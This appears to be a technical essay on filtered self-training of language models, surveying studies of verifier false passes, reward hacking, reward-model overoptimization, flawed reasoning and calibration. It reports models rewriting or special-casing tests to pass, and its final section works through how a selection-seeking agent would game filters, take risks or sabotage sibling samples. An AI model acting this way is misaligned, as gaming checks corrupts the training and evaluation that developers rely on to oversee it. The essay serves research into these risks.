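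Beating random guessing may also be too weak a condition in practice. With 64 possible results and a δ of 0.2 at every step, the first round shrinks the gap by 36% on a three-step problem but by only 0.0007% on a ten-step one.

Chang and colleagues tested the theory on three small models, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Phi-3-mini, with tasks such as converting numbers to binary. To match the theory, they reset the models' weights, pre-trained them to a chosen accuracy, and let them read only the previous step. Success rates roughly followed the predicted curves but rose faster. When the models started at chance on two steps, they failed to reach near-perfect accuracy, as predicted, but they still improved because the steps that had started above chance became almost perfect.

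Their explanation is that the trained models exaggerate whatever is most common in the data. The sampling temperature contributes to this, because a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. The default in these tests, 0.5, squares the odds between any two options for the next token. Repeated rounds at that setting would concentrate a policy on its most common choices even without a filter. This helps when the most common choice is correct but would do harm otherwise.

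Starting ability seems to matter outside such small tasks too. Koh and colleagues report that no variant of STaR they tried improved Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, so they used a different 3-billion-parameter model for that benchmark. They don't test whether guessing at several steps caused the failure.

### Shrinking variety

In real runs, a model's correct answers also become more alike. *B-STaR* measured this in Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, over nine rounds on MATH with 32 samples per problem. When the filter checked only the final answer, accuracy gains shrank and the share of correct solutions that were distinct fell sharply. The chance that the samples included several different correct solutions rose at first, then declined.

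Under perfect imitation, a filter that treats all correct answers alike doesn't narrow them, so the narrowing must have other causes. Possible causes include chance in small samples and the exaggeration of common patterns that Chang and colleagues observed. Solution methods may also differ in how often they succeed, and the q^t rule would then gradually remove the less reliable ones. *B-STaR* doesn't separate these causes, but its temperature of 1.0 rules out sharpening during sampling.

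Adding a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, prevented the decline. The filter took the lowest step score, from −1 to 1, added 1 if the final answer was correct, and kept outputs with a total above zero. The paper suggests that step scores preserve variety by favouring good reasoning. As stated, though, this rule keeps nearly all correct answers and also wrong ones whose lowest step score is positive, so wrong answers may account for part of the variety.

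*B-STaR* proposes choosing the temperature and pass mark again before every round. Its method tries different combinations on 600 training problems and picks the one with the highest average "balance score". The experiment aimed for 6 correct survivors per problem. For a problem with n survivors, n′ of them correct and distinct, the score is n′/n, multiplied by n′/6 if n′ is below 6. Two survivors, both correct and distinct, score 0.33 because there are too few of them. Sixty-four survivors, of which 16 are correct and distinct, score 0.25 because most are wrong.

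The chosen temperature was 0.5 in the first round, rose to 1.1 by the fifth, and stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 after that. The pass mark dropped from 0 to −0.1 after the first round and stayed there. So the procedure sampled with less randomness and filtered more strictly while the model was weak, then increased the randomness and relaxed the filter. The table gives percentages of test problems solved.

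| Method | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 32 attempts | GSM8K, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the original solutions | 17.0 | 60.8 | 36.6 |
| Repeated filtering, answer check only | 23.0 | 57.2 | 44.0 |
| Repeated filtering, with step scores | 23.2 | 62.6 | 46.8 |
| *B-STaR* | 27.8 | 67.2 | 53.8 |

With the answer check alone, the model solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 32 attempts, as Zhu and colleagues also found when they trained only on successes. Adjusting the temperature without changing the pass mark reached 53.1% on GSM8K, which was most of the gain there. On MATH, adjusting either one alone never exceeded 25.0%. Using the final settings from the start gave 40.4% on GSM8K and 18.2% on MATH, well below the standard fixed settings, so the model benefited from changing the settings over time, not from a high temperature itself.

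The advantage was smaller with a stronger model. On Llama-3.1-8B, *B-STaR* reached 29.2% on MATH, compared with 28.2% for the best alternative, a version of ReST-EM that also used step scores.

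## What a filter lets through

Filtering makes the outputs that pass more common, whether or not they should have passed. An output can pass by mistake, as when a program rewrites the tests that should have caught it. An output with a correct answer can also bring faulty reasoning or unwanted habits into the training data if the filter does not check for them. A stricter verifier prevents mistaken passes, but it may do nothing about the reasoning and habits.

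### The arithmetic of false passes

Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a prompt are sound and 2% cheat in a way that always fools the verifier. The filter passes 22% of the answers, so cheating answers make up 2/22, or 9%, of the training data. A model that imitates the surviving answers perfectly will cheat 9% of the time, about four and a half times as often as before. This share depends heavily on how often the model solves the prompt without cheating.

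| Sound answers | Cheats | Cheats among the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 2% | 29% |
| 1% | 2% | 67% |

Rules that give hard prompts more weight therefore give cheats more weight too. If the first and last rows were two prompts in one training set and the developer pooled all the survivors, 4% of them would be cheats. If the developer instead sampled each prompt until one output passed and kept only that output, the expected share would be 34%.

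A verifier's random mistakes do less lasting damage than a trick that always fools it. Suppose no trick can fool the verifier, but it passes a random 5% of wrong answers. If 20% of answers are right, 17% of the first round's survivors are wrong, nearly twice the share of the cheats above. In the second round, only 5% of those wrong answers pass again, so their share falls to 1%, while the share of cheats that always pass stays at 9%.

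The share of cheats stays as low as 9% only if the model learns to reproduce just its successful honest attempts. It may instead learn to try the honest method more often and keep failing at the same rate. Honest attempts, which start as 98% of the outputs, then pass only about 20% of the time in every round, and each round multiplies the odds of cheating by 4.9. The share of cheats rises from 2% to 9%, 33%, 71% and 92% over four rounds.

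### A small leak of cheats

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that makes false passes easy to count. The model receives one file with a Countdown puzzle and another with the test that checks the solution, and it may edit both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, but also by changing the target number or rewriting the test to accept any answer. A separate check, not used in training, shows whether the model solved the original puzzle.

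To prepare training data, they collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those, fewer than 200, were cheats. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it occasionally did when it could not find a solution. The arithmetic above implies that most of the cheats would come from such cases.

They then fine-tuned smaller models on the survivors and trained them further with GRPO, rewarding any run that passed the test. Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat under GRPO. With it, several models that had been honest began cheating within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles. It nearly always rewrote the test, whereas a 3-billion-parameter model that had discovered cheating during GRPO changed the target number. Fine-tuning on the survivors seems to have made models more likely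 to cheat and taught them a particular way to do it.

Not every model was susceptible, and Llama3.1-8B almost never cheated. When Khalifa and colleagues held the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and varied the share of cheats, cheating developed more slowly and was usually less common with a 5% share than with 10% or 20%. Some models also cheated on ordinary programming problems. Of the HumanEval solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, 3% were exploit-like before any of this training and 38% were after it. An AI judge identified those solutions, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial, so the size of the rise is less certain than the figures for the puzzles.

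### Selecting hard on a flawed score

A reward model's mistakes are rarely as clear-cut as a rewritten test. It may score a poor answer slightly too high, and how much this matters depends on how selective the filter is. In the four-output example, suppose that output A, which the reward model scores 10, is a flattering but empty answer worth only 2, and that the other three scores are accurate.

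| Selection | Share of A | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Fixed mark of 6, any number of rounds | 17% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Best-of-2 | 19% | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| Best-of-4 | 34% | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Best-of-8 | 57% | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| Best-of-4, three rounds | 99.9% | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Mild selection improves true quality because it removes D faster than it promotes A. Stronger best-of-n selection keeps raising the score while the answers get worse. The fixed pass mark also lets A through, but it does no further harm after the first round. Best-of-n can't make A more than n times as probable in one round, but the increases multiply over repeated rounds, so this limit soon gives little protection.

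In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old. Human judgements would have cost too much at the scale they needed, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then used a proxy to pick the best of n answers and scored that answer with the gold model.

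For best-of-n, the change in the gold score followed a simple formula:

gain = d × (α − β·d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, α sets how fast selection helps at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain as d grows. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and checked it against new data up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they allowed more selection before the gain declined.

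The formula gives a rough estimate of how fast repeated rounds could use up the benefit. If quality peaks at best-of-100, it returns to its starting level at about best-of-5,000,000. Repeated best-of-4 selection would then reach the peak after three or four rounds and lose the whole gain after eleven or twelve. This estimate extends the formula beyond the range Gao and colleagues tested, and assumes that each round reproduces its winners exactly and that nobody updates the reward model.

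Noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any gain in the score then comes from true quality, which rises half as fast as the score but never drops. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the drop to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for instance, the proxy may keep favouring longer answers after extra length stops helping.

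Gao and colleagues also optimized against the same proxies with PPO, which maximizes the score directly. PPO moved much further from the original policy for the same effect. But when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak. Choosing by rank instead of maximizing a graded reward therefore does not protect against a flawed reward model.

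More preference data helped, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how much. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Here M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data, and K is the allowed KL divergence. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and nothing is known about the rest. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M answers exceeds the average by an amount that grows only as the square root of log M.

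The law fitted their experiments closely (R² of 97% to 99%), with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It implies that developers should let K grow with log M. The divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, so n can rise roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The gain rises slowly, though, and going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

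The same problem arises when developers use best-of-n without training. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They present a theorem that, as n grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once.

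Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose answers are good between the 50th and 99th percentiles of the reward model's ranking, bad from there to the 99.999th, and good above that. Best-of-10 then returns a good answer 90% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000,000 almost always. If true quality rises and then falls once along the ranking, as it does in their simulation, the expected quality of the selected answer is guaranteed to change direction only once as the number of samples grows.

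The paper's remedy, HedgeTune, looks for that turning point. The developer collects a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the n at which a small increase no longer changes the expected true score. The method can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which picks a sample at random but is more likely to pick one with a high score. In a simulation where the reward model misranked only the top 5% of 60,000 answers, the tuned soft version achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards.

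HedgeTune needs true scores for part of the data, perhaps from a more expensive judge. A developer who trains on the winners would also have to apply the limit to all rounds together.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A filter on final answers accepts any reasoning that reaches the right answer, including reasoning with two errors that cancel out. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens by having people read the solutions. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model calculated six masks a day, claimed that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the correct answer, 12.

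Researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways. One method sampled 96 solutions per problem and applied STaR's filter on final answers. Another fine-tuned the model on the dataset's human-written solutions. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote on the final answer or a reward model picked one. For each model, annotators looked for mistakes in 200 solutions with correct final answers.

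| Training | Selection at test time | Wrong final answer | Flawed reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then filter | majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Filter on final answers | reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Best-of-96 by reward model | reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

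The models in the first two rows are almost equally accurate, but the filtered model's correct answers rested on flawed reasoning nearly twice as often. The human judgements are noisy. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater were enough. This range overlaps with the one for training on human solutions, 4.8% to 18.0%. Adding a filter after training on human solutions had no significant effect on the reasoning, which suggests that most of the flaws came from the starting model and that the filter failed to remove them. Uesato and colleagues foresaw this problem, so when they started from the untrained model, they didn't reuse samples from early rounds, which contained many reasoning errors.

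The reward model in the last row was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its predictions for individual steps agreed with human labels for those steps 85% of the time, and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for such a model than working out the answer. Selecting by its score therefore checked the reasoning indirectly, and outperformed selecting by the correct answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer. Elsewhere, such as when the goal is to please a user, a bad step may help.

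### Overconfidence

Dropping every failure could also leave a model poor at recognizing when it is wrong. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EPICAR* that STaR makes models overconfident because it trains them on correct solutions and never shows them an incorrect one marked as such. To measure confidence, they ask the model whether its own answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They then group answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups to get the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

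The paper's results from running STaR on MATH are less uniform than its argument implies. Its alternative, EPICAR, also trains on the failures, but only as examples to which the right response is "no, this answer is incorrect".

| Model | Before training | After STaR | After EPICAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
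| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

STaR sharply raised the calibration error in only one of the six models, Qwen-3-4B, and changed it by at most 0.023 in either direction in the others. After STaR, Qwen-3-4B was better at giving correct answers more confidence than incorrect ones, but its overall level of confidence was wrong. A simple rescaling reduced its error from 0.273 to 0.154, compared with 0.093 for the original model after the same rescaling. Filtering on success can therefore harm calibration, but these experiments don't show that it regularly does.

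EPICAR had a lower error than STaR in four of the six models and a higher one in the two smallest. Its gains came from using outputs that a filter would have thrown away, without making any of them more probable.

### Traits in honest data

A trait that is uncorrelated with passing doesn't spread on average. If 30% of a model's answers use a certain phrase, and so do 30% of its correct answers, training on the correct ones leaves the phrase at 30%. If 40% of the correct answers use it, the phrase rises to 40% even if it does nothing to make answers correct, much as a neutral gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one. This assumes that the model trains on each output with the same prompt that produced it.

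In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) changed the prompt between sampling and training. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by making a special exception for that case. During sampling, an instruction told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write such exceptions, and it did so 28% of the time. They then sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, removed any remaining cheats, and checked many of the 146 surviving answers by hand. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these answers with the instruction removed.

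On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model cheated more than the original GPT-4o-mini. Training on the same honest answers with the instruction left in place reduced cheating, as expected. The difference probably came from the reasoning the model wrote before each program. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In one passage, it considered adding a workaround for the wrong test, then decided to implement the correct logic first.

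A model that copied these 146 answers perfectly would never cheat, so the effect must come from partial learning. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that without the instruction a model discusses the tests in 10% of its answers and cheats in 20% of those, or 2% overall. Training raises the share of answers that discuss the tests to 50%, while the honest endings only halve the rate of cheating in those answers, to 10%, so the model now cheats 5% of the time. Suppose another model already discusses the tests in 60% of its answers and cheats in 80% of those, or 48% overall. The same training might bring these rates to 50% and 40%, which would reduce its cheating to 20%.

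The results for other models fit this pattern. Training on honest answers from GPT-4o-mini increased cheating in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a lot to begin with. But in every model, training without the instruction led to more cheating than training with it.

Azarbal and colleagues used this comparison to test another explanation, subliminal learning. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who named it, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, wrote seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on this data acquired the trait even after the researchers filtered out any references to it, as long as teacher and student had the same base model. In the programming experiment, the effect carried over to other base models, so it can't be purely subliminal. It was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, where subliminal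 learning may have added to it.

Filtered self-training always meets the condition of a shared base model. This could matter when developers restart from the original weights after each round, because they train those weights on text from a later version of the same model. A restart may therefore not remove a trait the later version has picked up, even if the filter removes every visible sign of it. None of these experiments tested that case.

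The programming result comes from one kind of task, and Azarbal and colleagues don't think its mechanism explains why the leading models cheat today. They point out that training on honest data without the instruction led to nearly as much cheating as training entirely on cheats. A reader objected that the comparison is uneven, because the training on cheats kept the instruction in the prompt and so partly taught the model to follow instructions. Other readers asked for a version that trains on the programs without the reasoning, which would show whether the tendency is passed on through the visible text. Azarbal and colleagues agreed this would be informative but had not done it.

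### When removing the cheats is enough

In the Countdown-Code experiments, Khalifa and colleagues deleted every cheat from the survivors, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest, and ran the same GRPO training as before. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any method they tried. The table compares the two setups.

| | Programming problems | Countdown-Code |
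|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the data | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
| Instruction to cheat while sampling | yes | no |
| Share of cheats before removal | 28% of outputs | 1.2% of survivors |
| Trained model | GPT-4o-mini and relatives | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Training after fine-tuning | none | GRPO |
| Cheating after removal | higher than before in GPT-4o-mini | near zero |

The most important difference is probably the instruction. GPT-4o-mini had it for every answer, so it could affect the reasoning in honest answers as well as in cheats, and deleting the cheats removed only part of its influence. o4-mini had no such instruction and cheated mainly when it was stuck, so its cheating was mostly confined to the examples that Khalifa and colleagues deleted. The teacher and the student also came from different companies, which makes subliminal learning unlikely.

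In one respect Countdown-Code was the harder test, because GRPO rewarded cheating for hundreds of steps after the fine-tuning, so even a weak leftover tendency had time to grow. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was one of the six models that hadn't learned to cheat when they went straight into GRPO, and it still didn't learn to when it was first fine-tuned on clean data. Khalifa and colleagues did not report the same experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B or Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without any bad examples.

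## What an agent that aims to be selected would choose

The filters described so far change a model whether or not it knows about them. If an agent knew about a filter and wanted its output to survive, its best choice would depend on the filter. We can work out that choice without settling whether any real model has this aim.

### One choice under three goals

Suppose an agent can answer a prompt in two ways. Option A scores 7 for certain, and option B scores 10 or 0 with equal chance. (They are unrelated to outputs A and B in the earlier tables.) Three agents with different goals face this choice:

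- The score-maximizer wants the highest expected score.
- The pass-seeker wants the best chance of reaching a fixed pass mark.
- The win-seeker wants the best chance of scoring highest among n samples, as best-of-n requires.

The win-seeker's chances depend on its rivals. Assume that the other n − 1 samples score independently, with every value from 0 to 10 equally likely. A score of 7 then beats any one rival with probability 0.7 and all of them with probability 0.7^(n−1). Option B wins when it scores 10 and loses when it scores 0, so it wins half the time, however many rivals there are.

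| Goal | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected score | 7 | 5 | A |
| Reach a mark of 6 | 100% | 50% | A |
| Reach a mark of 8 | 0% | 50% | B |
| Win best-of-2 | 70% | 50% | A |
| Win best-of-3 | 49% | 50% | B |
| Win best-of-8 | 8% | 50% | B |

To the win-seeker, option B is as good as a certain score of 5 at n = 2, 7.07 at n = 3 and 9.06 at n = 8.

The agents also respond differently to the size of a score. If option B's better outcome were 100 instead of 10, its expected score would be 50, and the score-maximizer would switch to it. The other two agents would not change their choices, because a score of 10 already clears both marks and beats every rival.

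### Selection as a utility function

In decision theory, a utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. All three agents fit this description. They differ only in the utility they give to a score s:

- For the score-maximizer, it is s itself.
- For the pass-seeker, it is 1 if s reaches the mark and 0 if it does not. The expected value of this step function is the chance of passing.
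- For the win-seeker, it is F(s)^(n−1), where F(s) is the share of rival scores no higher than s. Ignoring ties, this is the chance that a score of s beats all the rivals, so its expected value is the option's chance of winning.

If rivals' scores are uniformly distributed from 0 to 10, the win-seeker's utility is (s/10)^(n−1). At n = 2 this is the score divided by ten, so the win-seeker and the score-maximizer make the same choices between scores from 0 to 10. When n is 3 or more, the function curves upwards, so a gain near the top of the scale adds more utility than an equal gain near the bottom, and the win-seeker will accept a somewhat lower expected score for a chance at a top score.

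Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, showed that maximizing expected utility can also be described as maximizing the probability of meeting a benchmark. Any bounded, continuous utility function that rises with the outcome can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which makes it the cumulative distribution function of some random benchmark. If the benchmark is independent of the options, an option's expected rescaled utility equals the probability that its outcome is at least as good as the benchmark. Under best-of-n, the benchmark is the best rival's score, and under a fixed pass mark it is a constant.

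One of their interpretations is an agent that cares about passing a threshold but doesn't know exactly where it is. If the pass mark is 6 with probability p and 8 otherwise, option A passes with probability p and option B passes half the time, so the pass-seeker takes A when p is above one half. If the mark is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, a score of s passes with probability s/10, and the pass-seeker behaves like the score-maximizer. A developer could set this up by drawing a new mark uniformly at random for each output. This is equivalent to Russo's filter, which passes each output with a probability given by its score.

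Because of the equivalence, an agent's choice of option A at n = 2 doesn't show whether it wants a high score or wants to win. If the agent knows n, raising n to 3 distinguishes the two, because a score-maximizer still takes A and a win-seeker doesn't.

### When contests favour risk

In a contest with few winners, a gamble can be better than a guaranteed result with the same average. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* gives a rule for contests in which a fixed share of contestants win: a riskier performance is better when that share is less than half, and a safer one is better when it is more than half.

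Option B has the same average as a certain score of 5, but which one survives more often against the uniform rivals depends on the filter. If the filter keeps the best of three samples, the certain 5 survives 25% of the time and option B 50%. If it keeps the best two, the certain 5 fails only when both rivals beat it, so it survives 75% of the time, while option B still survives 50%. A win-seeker therefore has less reason to gamble under a filter that drops only the worst samples.

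Whether an agent gains from risk also depends on its own position. Suppose the rivals' scores follow a bell curve. The win-seeker's utility then curves upwards for low scores and flattens out for high ones. The turning point is the average score at n = 2, about 0.8 standard deviations above it at n = 4 and about 1.2 at n = 8. An agent well below the turning point gains from risk, and one well above it gains from caution. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, similarly advise contestants to maximize variability from a weak position and minimize it from a strong one. They also find that a moderate amount is best in some cases in between.

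With repeated rounds of selection, a given score becomes less likely to win because rivals' scores rise. After one round of best-of-4 on scores uniform from 0 to 10, a rival scores no higher than s with probability (s/10)^4. Option A then beats a single rival only 24% of the time, so the win-seeker prefers option B even at n = 2.

Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, asked whether such contests favor risk-takers. In their main model, each individual inherits a fixed choice among several lotteries. Each generation, the population splits at random into many groups of m. The individual with the best result in each group leaves m offspring who make the same choice, and the others leave none. The same math describes repeated best-of-n with perfect imitation.

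They found that small groups do not reliably favour risk. Three of their lotteries each average 1. One always gives 1. A mild gamble gives 1.5 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, and a long shot gives 2.5 one third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. In groups of two, the mild gamble beats the certain result in two thirds of contests, and the certain result beats the long shot equally often. Yet the long shot beats the mild gamble in five contests out of nine, so the best choice depends on what the rival chose.

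In large groups, the winner almost always has an exceptional result, so the lottery with the best upper tail takes over. Dekel and Scotchmer call this tail dominance. For every result above some level, the dominant lottery is at least as likely as any other to exceed that result, however poor its other results are.

Options A and B fit this pattern. Suppose a policy chooses B in a share b of its outputs and A in the rest, and B's outcome depends on luck that imitation can't copy, such as whether a server responds. The next policy's share of B is then 1 − (1 − b/2)^n + (b/2)^n. This equals b when n = 2, but B's share grows when n is 3 or more. With best-of-4 and a starting share of 10%, B makes up 51% of outputs after three rounds and 91% after six. Over those six rounds, the policy's average score falls from 6.8 to 5.2.

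Dekel and Scotchmer also compared many small contests with a single contest for the whole population. Suppose one lottery gives 1 or 2 with equal chance and another gives 0 or 2. The first is better, and it takes over when there are many small contests, because in some of them nobody gets a 2, so a 1 can win. In one huge contest somebody nearly always gets a 2, so the difference between 0 and 1 almost never matters. If offspring occasionally switch lotteries by mutation, each lottery dominates the population in the single contest about half the time.

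A developer who runs best-of-n separately for each prompt is in the first situation. A developer who kept only the best output from an enormous batch would be closer to the second, and might see little progress on ordinary outputs.

### No reason to do better than pass

The pass-seeker gains nothing from scoring above the mark. With a mark of 6, it values a certain 6, a certain 7 and a certain 10 equally. Any other preference it has, however weak, then decides among the options that pass. It might prefer a shorter answer, a familiar method or a particular political slant. A score-maximizer would give up such a preference if following it lowered the score enough, but the pass-seeker loses nothing by following it as long as the answer still passes.

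This indifference is complete only when the agent is sure to pass. Suppose the score contains random noise with a standard deviation of one point. An answer whose true quality is one point above the mark passes 84% of the time, one two points above passes 98%, and one three points above passes 99.9%. So a pass-seeker has a strong reason to build in some safety margin but almost no reason to improve beyond it.

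Below the mark, the utility is also flat, so failing badly is no worse for the agent than failing narrowly. Suppose the mark is 8 and an agent can choose any mixture of scores from 0 upwards with an average of at most 6. Its best plan is to score exactly 8 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise. *Skewing the odds* finds the same preference for winning by a little and losing by a lot in contests for identical prizes where each contestant's average performance is limited.

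Caps and tie-breaks can remove the flat region above the passing mark, where doing better does not improve the chance of selection. The *Zephyrus-R1* filter breaks ties between fully correct runs partly by length, so an agent that aimed to survive it would have a reason to be correct first and then brief.

Removing duplicates gives the agent a reason to use an unusual method. In the multiplication example, each of the three correct answers that split 24 had a one-in-three chance of being kept, while the only correct answer that split 17 was certain to be kept. An agent that knew the others would split 24 might therefore split 17, even though that method failed more often.

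### Rivals from the same model

Under best-of-n, an agent's output competes with other samples from its own policy for the same prompt. The benchmark therefore depends on how the agent chooses, which breaks the equivalence with expected utility. Castagnoli and Li Calzi show that the function that values an outcome can then change with the option being evaluated. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) later characterized standard expected utility as exactly the case in which the benchmark is independent of the options.

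Suppose three samples each choose between options A and B, and tied samples are equally likely to survive. The table shows one sample's chance of surviving.

| The other two choose | If it takes A | If it takes B |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 33.3% | 50% |
| A and B | 25% | 37.5% |
| B and B | 25% | 33.3% |

A sample that takes the other two samples' choices as given is more likely to be selected if it chooses B, whatever the others choose. But if all three reason this way, each is selected a third of the time, the same as if all three had chosen A, and the average score drops from 7 to 5. An agent that expects its siblings to choose as it does has a one-in-three chance with either option, so it has no selection-based reason to prefer one.

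When rivals have more options than A and B, they can all gamble without taking the largest possible risk. According to *Skewing the odds*, equilibrium strategies are generally skewed but never risk-maximizing. If two contestants must each average 5, it is an equilibrium for both to spread their scores evenly from 0 to 10. Each contestant's chance of winning is then proportional to its score, so no other gamble with the same average gives a better chance of winning. With three contestants and no upper limit on scores, the scores in the corresponding equilibrium range from 0 to 15, and half are below 3.75.

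Fang and Noe (2018) conclude in *Less competition, more meritocracy?* that strategic contestants take more risks in more competitive contests, which weakens the link between ability and selection. If samples behaved strategically, raising n could make the winner a worse guide to which way of answering is best.

With a moving mark, a pass-seeker also gains by lowering its rivals' scores. In best-of-3 against uniform rivals, option A wins 49% of the time, or 70% if the agent can reduce one rival's score to zero. Lowering rivals' scores doesn't help a score-maximizer, or a pass-seeker facing a fixed mark.

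GRPO's group-average baseline creates a similar incentive without a filter. When all eight outputs in a group pass, none is reinforced, but if one of them makes another fail, each of the seven that still pass gets a positive weight, about 0.38 after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists agents that want more reward than the alternative outputs receive, and notes that GRPO would select for an output that sabotaged the others in its group. Such agents might also be less likely to collude with one another.

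One sample can sabotage another only through something they share, such as a file system or a server that handles a limited number of requests. Samples that run in separate environments can compete only by scoring higher, so a developer can remove most of the incentive for sabotage by isolating them.

### Four meanings of being selected

So far, being selected has meant that a particular output survives. It could mean at least four things:

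- Passing: this output enters the training data.
- Copies: outputs like this one make up a large part of the survivors.
- Growth: training makes this kind of output more probable than it was.
- Persistence: the disposition behind the output is still present after later rounds.

These can favour four different choices. Suppose a model writes programs by four methods, and the filter in the first round runs a few visible tests. From the second round on, the developer adds hidden tests, which change how often each method passes. Assume that each new policy uses each method as often as it appears among the survivors, and that each method fails by chance, at a rate that imitation can't reduce.

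| Method | Starting share | Passes in round 1 | Share of round 1 survivors | Passes from round 2 | Share after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special-casing the visible tests | 5% | 100% | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Usual method | 60% | 80% | 57.1% | 60% | 19% |
| Shortcut | 25% | 90% | 26.8% | 50% | 2% |
| Careful method | 10% | 85% | 10.1% | 85% | 79% |

An agent that wants its output to pass would special-case the tests. One that wants many copies would use the usual method, which supplies over half of the survivors but becomes less common because its 80% pass rate is below the overall rate of 84%. An agent that wants growth would take the shortcut, which gains 1.8 percentage points, the most of the four methods, although special-casing grows fastest as a ratio. An agent that wants its disposition to persist would use the careful method, which barely gains in the first round but is the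 most common after six.

An agent that wants many copies of its output to pass the filter has a reason to write what is likely to appear in other samples for the same prompt, since its own sample adds at most one copy. A cap on the number of samples kept per prompt limits this advantage, and removing duplicates can eliminate it.

Growth depends on the training algorithm as well as on the filter. Redwood Research points out that methods such as PPO clip their updates, which limits how much an action's probability can change in one step, usually to around 20%. Beyond that limit, a higher return brings no further reinforcement. An agent that wanted growth would therefore stop caring about extra reward, much as the pass-seeker does above its mark, even though the training reward is still graded. Redwood Research adds that training could equally produce an agent that still wants reward but places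 little value on very large amounts of it.

If all the samples share a disposition, whichever one wins best-of-n carries it into the training data. An agent that cares only about the disposition persisting therefore has no reason to beat or hinder the other samples. It would compete with other dispositions in the same policy, and it would have to consider what else the developer might do. In the example where option B spreads under best-of-4, the falling average score might lead the developer to discard the new model, and B's gains would be lost.

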